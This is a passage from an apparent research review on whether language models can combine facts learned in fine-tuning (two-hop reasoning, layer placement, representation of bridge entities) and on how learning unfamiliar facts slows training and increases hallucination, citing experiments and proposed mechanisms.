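Combining two facts in a single forward pass is harder because information only moves up through the layers. Suppose a model stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and John Lennon's spouse in layer 10. By the time layer 20 produces John Lennon, layer 10 has already run. The song fact must therefore be stored in an earlier layer than the marriage fact. If each fact were stored in one random layer, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. With two randomly placed copies of each fact, a usable pair would exist 5/6 of the time. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that layer order alone therefore can't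 explain accuracy far below 50%.

### Two invented facts

Balesni's team invented 693 triplets of linked entities. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without chain of thought, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, and the team tested the models on the two-hop questions. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, bringing the training set to 68,580 examples.

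All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions with chain of thought. Without chain of thought, they scored at chance on the two-hop questions. Accuracy can miss partial progress, so Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions. In the two open models, these losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the right answer had no measurable advantage over wrong ones, as in the strict form of the reversal curse.

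They then tried two interventions on the models' internals. One was meant to store the facts in the order that a two-hop question uses them. They taught Llama the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, taught it the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and then trained all layers on the worked two-hop questions. After two rounds of this, the loss was slightly lower but still close to chance.

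The other intervention added a loss that pushed the layer 10 activations at the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse" towards the bridge entity. One version rewarded activations from which the model would output "Hay", and another rewarded similarity to the vector that represents "Hay" as an input word. Neither helped. But the added loss reached zero only on the training questions and stayed high on the test questions, so the models never learned to identify new bridge entities this way. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether learning to identify them would help.

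Models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document. Llama scored above chance without chain of thought when each document said that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. This is weak evidence that the model combines facts, because such a document also trains it to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two sentences, and it fell to chance with ten couples, although the loss was still better than random.

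Llama also scored above chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts among ten unrelated triplets, so that it didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights. The task still isn't trivial for a model of this size. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and gave them prompts with three people's birth years and three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The transformers chose the right year about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text.

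More training on the separate facts doesn't seem to be enough for a model to combine them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that recall of injected facts nearly reached its maximum within a few passes over the fine-tuning data, while accuracy on chained questions rose much more slowly and levelled off at a low level. The gap remained in larger models, and injecting more facts at once tended to widen it.

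### One invented fact and one natural one

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had to supply Scala's creator from pretraining. They built 17 such datasets, each with about 20 invented facts.

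The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without chain of thought. If it combined facts perfectly, and knowing one fact were independent of knowing the other, it would score

$$0.99\times0.65\approx0.64$$

So it reached $0.20/0.64\approx31\%$ of the ceiling.

That share includes lucky guesses. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the test on the same model and got 17%, with a ceiling of 67%. The model had scored 8% before learning anything about the invented people, and subtracting 8 points from both the score and the ceiling gives a share of $0.09/0.59\approx15\%$. The loss in the original experiment was well below the loss for random answers, so the ability seems real, but it's weak.

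Balesni and colleagues found the contrast with two invented facts surprising. In preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, number of passes and use of paraphrases didn't explain it.

### The machinery that puts a new fact to use

A new fact is useful only if the rest of the network can retrieve and apply it. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) divides this work among three groups of components. A component is a feed-forward layer or an attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) at a particular layer and position. Suppose a model has learned from fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and is then asked what language people in his city speak.

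- Informative components store the new link from John Doe to Tokyo as a change in their weights.
- Upstream components process the question and produce the representation of John Doe that triggers this link.
- Downstream components take the resulting representation of Tokyo and turn it into "Japanese".

Only the informative components need to change in fine-tuning. The others should already exist from pretraining. To find them, Feng and colleagues measured how interventions on a component $C$ would change $R$, the log probability of the right answer:

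$$I_C=R[W_C\leftarrow W'_C]-R\qquad D_C=R[y_C\leftarrow f_C(z'_C,W_C)]-R$$

The informative score $I_C$ is the gain from giving the original model the fine-tuned weights $W'_C$ for that component alone. The downstream score $D_C$ is the gain from keeping the component's old weights $W_C$ but computing its output $y_C$ from $z'_C$, the input it would receive if fine-tuning had changed the layers below. An upstream score measures how much more the component matters once the layers above it have their new weights. (They estimated all three with gradients, because running every intervention would be slow.)

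They fine-tuned OLMo-7b on two small datasets. In FIRST-HOP, the new fact comes first, as with John Doe's city. In SECOND-HOP, it comes second. For example, the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. For first-hop facts, the informative components were mostly feed-forward layers in the lower and middle part of the network, at the person's name. For second-hop facts, they were in the top layers, at the last word of the question. This fits the idea that the model does two lookups in order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, likewise found that models retrieve facts about an unnamed subject from deeper layers than facts about a named one.

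Freezing layers during fine-tuning confirmed that it matters which layers are updated. The figures below are the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is best and guessing gives 9.5.

| Layers that fine-tuning could change | FIRST-HOP: the fact itself | FIRST-HOP: two-hop question | SECOND-HOP: the fact itself | SECOND-HOP: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
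| First 24 only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 only | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the facts perfectly whichever layers fine-tuning could change, but its ability to use them depended on which layers held them. A fact confined to the last eight layers nearly fits the definition of shallow knowledge, because the model can state it but can't use it as the first step of a two-step inference. The model can still use it as the second step.

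These results make the layer-order experiment by Balesni and colleagues less decisive. They put the second facts in layers 12 to 24 of a 32-layer model, and in OLMo, facts confined to the first 24 layers were of little use as second hops. This may explain the failure, though the models differ.

### Where that machinery comes from

Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops the mechanism for combining facts when it is trained on the implications of facts it has already learned. If a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence saying he speaks Japanese, it can either memorize the sentence or learn to derive it from the stored city. If the implication comes first, the model has no stored city to derive it from.

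One experiment tested this with made-up relations. It paired each city with an animal, such as Tokyo with the tiger, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model trained on facts and implications about 80 people, then learned only the "dax" facts about 20 new people and had to work out their animals. It did much better if the facts about the first 80 people had come before their implications, or been mixed with them, than if all the implications had come first. The model learned the training data equally well in all three orders. It still improved slightly when the implications came first, so some other mechanism probably contributes.

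In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues took the change in weights from learning the implications and added it to a model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the weight change from training on the implications alone, without the facts, improved it only to 8.38. So the transferred weights contained a way of getting from a stored city to an animal, along with some memorized answers.

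This suggests an explanation for the signature that doesn't depend on the facts being learned late in training. Ordinary text states facts and, elsewhere, their consequences. A fine-tuning set that states each fact in isolation gives a model no practice in using the facts, and it would give none if it were used in pretraining either.

The learning rate also matters. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, OLMo appeared to learn the facts as well as it did at $3\times10^{-6}$, but it was clearly worse at using them. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 showed the same effects more weakly, and only at different learning rates. A researcher who tunes the learning rate only until a model can recite its new facts may therefore end up with a model that can't combine them.

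### An entity as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that a model may fail to combine two facts if it represents the entity they share differently as an output and as an input. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" shapes the activations that make the model produce the word "Hay", whereas in "Hay was born in Showing" the model starts from the word itself. To answer a two-hop question, the model has to use the activations it produced for Hay as an output as the input to the next lookup. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay" out and can then read it as an input.

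This should also apply to Scala, since an invented fact about Nadia's favourite language trains Scala only as an output, yet the model could sometimes name Scala's creator. The hypothesis can still hold if pretraining has already made the output and input representations of familiar entities similar. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this. It proves that, in a simplified model, the two representations of a bridge entity stay nearly perpendicular, and two-hop questions fail, unless the training data includes examples that map the entity to itself. These examples resemble the Identity Bridge sentences that help with reversal. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) finds that adding them is enough for two-hop reasoning to work in synthetic tasks, and its tests on real language suggest that pretraining already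 provides something similar.

Shi tested the idea directly by editing facts. After fine-tuning a model to say, for example, that a person is a citizen of Japan instead of some other country, Shi asked for the head of state of that person's country of citizenship. The models could state the new citizenship 97% to 100% of the time, but answered only about 30% of 213 such questions correctly.

Shi then took the activations that the original model produces for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan" and pasted them at the end of the phrase describing her country. This raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models on the fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. Pasting activations for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20% accuracy on any of the models tested. The second fact was therefore available all along, but the model lacked a usable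 representation of Japan at the end of that phrase.

Fine-tuning had hardly produced one. In layer 24 of 28, the activations for "the country she is a citizen of" were closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after it. Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds a loss that pulls them towards the new country:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d)-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

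Here $h_t(d)$ is the edited model's activation in layer $t$ at the end of the description, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation when it reads the new entity's name. Another term in the loss keeps the countries that the model associates with other people unchanged. With this loss, Qwen's accuracy on the 213 questions rose from 30% to 71% without any two-hop training examples. On the benchmark with invented people and real entities, Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%.

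Shi tested the hypothesis by changing only the target of the loss. When the activations were pulled towards the vector that makes the model output "Japan", accuracy was just 22% to 23% across three models. Another target came from a model about to repeat a name it had just read, which it did at least 99% of the time. This target worked nearly as well as LEGIBLE (67% on Qwen). So one set of activations can serve as both an output and an input, though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't tend to produce such activations.

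### Two new facts, or a new bridge entity?

The experiments by Balesni and colleagues with invented and semi-invented facts differ in two ways. In the one that failed completely, both facts and the bridge entity, Hay, were new. In the one that partly succeeded, only one fact was new and the bridge entity was real. Either difference might explain the results.

| New facts | Bridge entity | Study | Result without chain of thought |
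|---|---|---|---|
| None | Familiar | Shi | 51–54% correct |
| First | Familiar | Balesni and colleagues | About 20% correct |
| First | Familiar | Feng and colleagues | Average rank 0.0 (guessing: 9.5) |
| First, replacing an old fact | Familiar | Shi | 30% correct |
| Second | Familiar | Feng and colleagues | Average rank 1.8 (guessing: 9.5) |
| Both, replacing old facts | Familiar | Shi | 85–89% with LEGIBLE, 2–10% with AlphaEdit |
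| Both | New | Balesni and colleagues | Chance |

Ranks and percentages aren't comparable. A model can rank the right language first among 20 and still write something else when it answers freely.

The row with two new facts and a familiar bridge could settle the question, but it has no separate figure for ordinary fine-tuning. The 85–89% is also hard to interpret, because the right answer is a word that the model has just learned to produce. Fine-tuned models in the same study often produced such words by mistake, naming the new bridge entity instead of the answer in 25% to 56% of their errors. AlphaEdit did badly, as expected, because it attaches a new fact to the name of that fact's subject, and the question never names the second fact's subject.

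A better test would teach a model many facts of both kinds, such as which real programming language each invented person likes and which invented prize each language has won. The right prize would then be one of many trained answers, so a model that picked one at random would rarely be right.

The nearest evidence comes from models trained from scratch on symbols. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts, with 20 facts about each entity, and on two-hop questions built from only some of those facts. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second hop of a training question, even when the first fact had only appeared alone. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long the model trained.

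The failures depended on whether the model had practised using the second fact. An unfamiliar bridge entity cannot explain them, because the data was split by fact, so the bridge entity in a failed question would usually have appeared in dozens of other facts. Late learning cannot explain them either, because the model learned all its facts in the same phase.

This small model represented the bridge entity well, and the errors came from its upper layers. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. A linear map from layer 5 to the top layer approximated this step almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers must do their own lookup. Training those layers to start from internal representations greatly improved accuracy on the failed questions.

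This seems to contradict Shi, who found that the bridge failed and the second hop worked. But Shi's second facts came from pretraining, where the model had probably used many of them as second hops. With two invented facts, the bridge and the second hop could both fail, which would explain why accuracy falls from 20% to chance.

Practice with each fact can't be strictly necessary in a large pretrained model, though, because OLMo could use the new mayor of Tokyo as a second hop. A familiar bridge may help there. The results with made-up animals also suggest this, since the new people in that test lived in the same cities as the people in training. In the Russ and Hay experiment, by contrast, every test triplet had a bridge that the model had never used in a two-hop question. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), where the bridge is one of 100,000 people,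 models likewise failed to give the birthday of a held-out person's friend even when they could name the friend and knew the friend's birthday.

### How well models combine pretrained facts

A failure to combine facts is a signature of fine-tuning only if models do better with comparable pretrained facts. Scores on questions about real-world facts can be misleadingly high. A model asked for the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" may have read the answer to that whole question, or it may associate the song with Yoko Ono without going through John Lennon. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on questions about real-world facts and removed those that a model could answer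 from only part of the question. Without chain of thought, many models scored zero in most categories.

Some of the success does come from combining facts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) found signs of two-step recall in more than 80% of prompts for certain types of relation, but the evidence that models used the bridge to find the second fact was weaker and varied by type of prompt. In one check, Shi replaced the starting entity with one that had a different bridge, and the original answer stayed the same in 7.9% of cases. This suggests that shortcuts accounted for a small share of those answers.

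Shortcuts can also inflate scores on questions about implanted facts. Documents for synthetic document fine-tuning often spell out a fact's consequences, so a model may recall an answer that seems to require combining two facts. Shi found that CaKE, a method that adds worked reasoning examples to the training text, helped only on questions whose answer was already in that text.

Shi's edits allow a fairly close comparison because the original and edited facts belong to the same chains. Qwen failed on 46% of the questions with its original knowledge and on 70% after fine-tuning, a likelihood ratio of $0.70/0.46\approx1.5$. A stricter scoring rule, which rejects answers that also name the bridge or the old answer, gives $0.85/0.65\approx1.3$. Under either rule, one failure would raise an observer's probability that the fact was fine-tuned from 50% to about 60%.

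Even this comparison doesn't match the facts for plausibility, since each edit contradicts a fact the model learned in pretraining. Shi also fine-tuned Qwen on the true versions of the same facts. Accuracy on the original questions fell only from 54% to 46%, a ratio of about 1.2, which suggests that much of the larger drop came from competition with the old fact. The true facts were already in the model from pretraining, so this isn't a test of facts learned only in fine-tuning. On questions with other second facts, the same training reduced accuracy from 75% to 57%. It also reduced recall of unrelated facts from 75% to 69%, so some of the harm was general.

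The baseline also depends heavily on the model. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions combining natural facts that rarely occur together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Guessing the most common answer scores below 5%. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. For the two newer models, the question was followed by a count from 1 to 300, which gave them more tokens to process before answering. Without this filler, they scored 17% and 46%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly, and there is a small chance that some of it went undetected.

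More recent models go further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts. One prompt required a model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was right every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%.

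Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from being a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. A fact stored in layers too early to be used on the first pass would then be available on the next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that looping also fixed the two-hop failures in their small model, because layers that had learned to look up facts from words could then look them up from internal representations.

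The better a model is at combining pretrained facts, the more strongly a failure suggests that a fact was implanted. GPT-4 failed on 90.3% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, so even if it failed on every question about an implanted fact, the likelihood ratio would be only $1/0.903\approx1.1$. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 40%, so its ratio could be as high as 2.5. Both ratios are upper limits because they assume that the model always fails on implanted facts. The tests used only facts that the models already knew, and a model that is better at combining those may also be better at combining implanted ones.

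## Slow learning of unfamiliar facts and the hallucination that follows

Reversed and two-hop questions test a fact after the model has learned it, while two other reported signatures appear during learning. A model learns unfamiliar facts, meaning ones it could not answer before fine-tuning, more slowly than it fits examples it already knows. It also hallucinates more once it has learned many unfamiliar facts. Hallucination here mostly means a confident wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning. It also includes confident answers to questions the model should have declined, and evidence about one kind may not apply to the other.

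Researchers usually measure both signatures in one experiment, tracking a model's accuracy on its training facts and on old facts that the training set leaves out.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

A common conjecture is that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, using short questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" built from Wikidata entries.

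They first had to find out which facts the model knew. For each question they used ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples of the same type. From each prompt they took the model's top answer (the one it gives when it always picks the likeliest next token) and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. These 170 answers placed each fact in one of four categories:

- Highly known (24% of the facts): the top answer is right for all ten prompts.
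- Maybe known (23%): the top answer is right for some prompts only. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes said Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan.
- Weakly known (17%): the top answer is never right, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown (36%): none of the 170 answers is right.

A model might encode a fact and still answer wrongly 170 times, but this seems rare. After fine-tuning on other facts, the models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions classed as unknown.

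Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts. Giving a real person a false birthplace may replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Inventing the person avoids this, but leaves out the more common case in which the model has heard of someone and lacks one fact about them. These objections apply, respectively, to experiments on implanted falsehoods and on invented people.

### Learning the unknown facts

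Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of question types, but the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. The test questions were about entities that were not in the training sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. Training ran for 50 passes over the data, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes. By then the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, test accuracy fell. When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the best pass to 38.8% at the end.

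A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the shortage of known facts could explain poor results even if the unknown facts do no harm. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by deleting the unknown examples and training on the rest. At the best pass through the data, deleting them made almost no difference. After 50 passes, models trained with the unknown examples did worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples.

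They summarized the pattern with a linear regression across all the training sets and passes:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has fitted so far. The regression explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy. When half the training examples are unknown, fitting them should lower test accuracy by about 4 points, close to the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%.

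Some old knowledge can suffer much more than that average indicates. The next table gives accuracy on two kinds of old fact after training on one category at a time.

| Training facts | Highly known: best pass | Highly known: after 50 passes | Maybe known: best pass | Maybe known: after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% | 60.1% | 58.8% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
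| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 36.6% |

A model trained for 50 passes on unknown facts got wrong 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before. Stopping training early prevented nearly all of this loss, but mostly because the model had not learned the new facts. Early stopping is therefore useful to a developer who only wants the model to learn a question format, but not to one trying to implant a fact.

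### What later work confirmed, and a limit

The original study used one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set reached 93% in the first one or two passes, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed at about 96% when the training set contained only known facts. The two larger models ended at about 85%, compared with 95% to 97% when trained only on known facts. Losses were larger, at 18 to 21 points, on facts that the models had only half known.

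*Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other studies that found the effect in long-form writing and in instruction data. The evidence from ordinary instruction data is not always strong, though. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, accuracy on old facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. The final accuracy was more than 7 points below the peak but less than 3 points below the starting accuracy, and that smaller drop amounts to about six of the 229 test questions.

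Fine-tuning can cause loss even without new facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B only on maybe known facts, and about 21% of Qwen's highly known facts and 14% of Llama's still dropped to a lower category. Some of these changes are noise, because the categories depend on random prompts and samples, but a retest of the original model suggested that training caused many of them. The same training moved 3% of Qwen's unknown facts and 8% of Llama's into the top two categories, although none of those facts was in the training set. The unknown category therefore includes some facts that a model can produce once it gets better at answering questions.

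### Hallucination during pretraining

Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to be sure which facts are new to them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented biographies, adapted from those Allen-Zhu and Li used to study reversal. A typical model had 44 million parameters and learned six facts about each of 64,000 people. The tests used sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person, so it couldn't answer correctly just by reproducing a memorized sentence.

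Learning went through three stages. The model first learned how common each university, city or employer was. Its performance then stayed flat for a long stretch, during which it could not recall facts about particular people. Finally, it began to link people to their facts. The flat stretch grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so new facts can be slow to learn in pretraining as well.

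Zucchet's team also tested the models on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The best a model can do for a stranger is to predict each answer as often as it occurs in the whole population. Suppose there are 50 equally common universities. A model that spreads its bets evenly has a loss of $\ln 50\approx3.9$. A model that puts 90% on one university at random and spreads the rest has an average loss of

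$$0.02\times(-\ln 0.9)+0.98\times\Big(-\ln\frac{0.1}{49}\Big)\approx6.1$$

A loss above the first figure therefore indicates overconfidence. The models' loss rose above it shortly after the flat stretch ended, just as they began to learn facts about the people in their training data. They were less confident about people outside that data, but still far too confident. The models had not been fine-tuned, so confident answers about unknown people are not a sign of fine-tuning.

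Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people. Knowledge of the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people, a method known as replay, reduced the final loss and helped the models recover, but it didn't prevent the initial collapse.

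One more run separates the effect of unfamiliar people from the effect of late training. The model had seen 8,000 "celebrities" often in pretraining and 120,000 other people rarely, and it could give about half of the facts about the second group. Fine-tuning on that group raised the figure to nearly 70% without the sudden loss of old knowledge. The text was of the same kind as in the damaging runs and came equally late, but the people in it had already appeared in pretraining.

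### Why old answers go wrong

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they make different predictions about which facts should suffer and when.

#### Answering without grounds

The simplest explanation is behavioural. Rewarding a model for answers it had no basis for may teach it to answer whether or not it knows. Gekhman and colleagues favour this view because performance also fell on seven types of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where places are located made the model worse at saying who founded things. Losses on the untrained types were smaller, at up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained types.

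They also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions at its best pass and 56% at the end, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points. This result is consistent with the behavioural view, but also with any explanation in which the new facts cause the hallucination, because the change removed those facts from the training data.

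#### Ignoring the name

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose that the model learns a shortcut. When asked for the occupation of someone it has little information about, the model can do fairly well by ignoring the name and answering "actor". Training on many such questions strengthens the shortcut, which then overrides information the model has stored.

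They work this out for a one-layer transformer, where the score of an answer $a$ is a weighted average of what the subject's name suggests and what the question's wording suggests:

$$\text{score}(a)=\alpha\,V_{a,\text{name}}+(1-\alpha)\,V_{a,\text{question}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the name. Suppose a botanist's name adds 4 to the score for "botanist", the question's wording adds 2 to the score for "actor", and everything else is zero. The model answers correctly if $4\alpha>2(1-\alpha)$, or $\alpha>1/3$. If the fact is stored weakly, so that the name adds only 1, the model needs $\alpha>2/3$. A shift of attention away from names therefore causes errors on weakly stored facts first.

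Each training example moves $\alpha$ towards whichever part of the prompt better predicted the right answer. For an obscure person, the better predictor is often the question's wording. All questions about occupations share that wording, so the shift affects the answer for every person the model might be asked about.

To test this in Llama-7B, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets with the same question types and the same three answers (USA, soccer and actor). One set had questions about popular entities and the other had questions about obscure ones. They tested both trained models on questions with different answers, where the shortcut fails. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular entities and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, and the model trained on obscure entities attended less to names. The accuracy gap was largest for the less popular test questions, as the theory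 predicts.

In a separate simulation, every fine-tuning fact had already appeared in pretraining, but fine-tuning on the rarer ones still did more harm. The gap shrank as the model saw the rare facts more often during further pretraining. So fine-tuning on a fact the model has already seen can still do this kind of damage if the model has stored it weakly.

#### Interference between stored facts

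New facts might instead damage old ones because the model stores them in the same weights. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. After training on a million new places, it lost 39 points of accuracy on real places when the new names looked real, and at most 4 when they were identifiers.

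Replacing some pieces of the realistic names with random ones gave intermediate results. With 10,000 new places, the model forgot more when its representations of the new names, measured before fine-tuning, were closer to those of real cities. It lost 2.1 points with identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 with the partly randomised names, and 10.3 with the most realistic names.

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Let $k_x$ be the representation of a place $x$, and $u_y$ the output direction for a country $y$. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country $y$ for Milan by

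$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two places overlap. It is large for Bergadena, so Milan also moves towards Greece, and much smaller for an identifier. Many such nudges can add up until Greece overtakes Italy.

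Kaplan and colleagues argue that a behavioural explanation can't easily account for this, because training on either kind of name rewards ungrounded answers equally. But identifiers look nothing like real names, so a model could learn to give ungrounded answers only when it sees an identifier, and the graded results would fit a habit that spreads to similar names. The experiment also covers only questions that the model used to answer correctly, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning makes a model more willing to answer questions it should decline.

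The results from Kaplan and colleagues do count against another idea, that new answers become more likely everywhere. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. But Kaplan and colleagues also taught their model a million facts linking identifier places to identifier countries. If those answers had spread regardless of the subject, the model should have started giving them for real cities, but it lost only 4 points.

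#### Attention to key entities

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining on reworded biographies. Half of those 2,000 then supplied the known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half served as the test set. The remaining 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

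A control model was trained only on questions about known people. For each of four other models, all the training questions about one type of fact, such as birth years, were about unknown people. Compared with the control, accuracy on that type fell by more than half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. Accuracy fell little on the other three types, and on real-world questions it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The damage was much milder when the training data kept even some questions about known people for the affected type.

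The team then measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began its answer, averaged over the middle and later layers. Both attention to the name and accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose.

To test whether reduced attention to names caused the hallucination, they penalised changes to the attention layers' outputs during fine-tuning. Hallucination on the affected type and on real-world questions became much less severe, but attention to names on the real-world questions fell further than it had without the penalty. This suggests that something else in the attention layers' output also matters.

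The damage also depended more on wording than on meaning. The team trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd. Performance fell by 25.6% on the trained task and by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning (whether the year is even). It fell by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. This fits the shortcut theory, in which the damage spreads through the words that questions share. It may also explain why Gekhman's models got worse at types of question they had not trained on.

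#### Which explanation fits which result

Timing helps distinguish the shortcut from interference. A model needs the shortcut only until it has learned the new facts. Once it can place thousands of invented towns in the right countries, it must be using their names. Interference should instead grow as the model stores more facts.

The slow loss of highly known facts looks like interference. In both Gekhman's and Kaplan's experiments, well-known facts were almost unharmed at first and deteriorated as the model learned the unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues also trained only the feed-forward layers. The model still learned 94% of the new facts, and accuracy on old facts ended at 78%, the same as in normal fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention weights, the model learned 1% of the new facts and accuracy on old ones ended at 93%. The loss therefore didn't require changes to the attention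 weights, although attention can still shift when its weights are fixed because its inputs change.

The early losses look more like the shortcut. In Dang's experiment, accuracy on the affected type had fallen by about half after a single pass, and the loss was about the same size after 20 passes, when the model had learned nearly all the new facts. The model had also learned the old facts in that test only during the extra round of pretraining, some from as few as five wordings. A shift of attention should hurt such weakly stored facts first. Gekhman's table shows a milder case. At the best pass, training on unknown facts instead of highly known ones lowered accuracy by 7 points on maybe known facts and 3 points on highly known ones.

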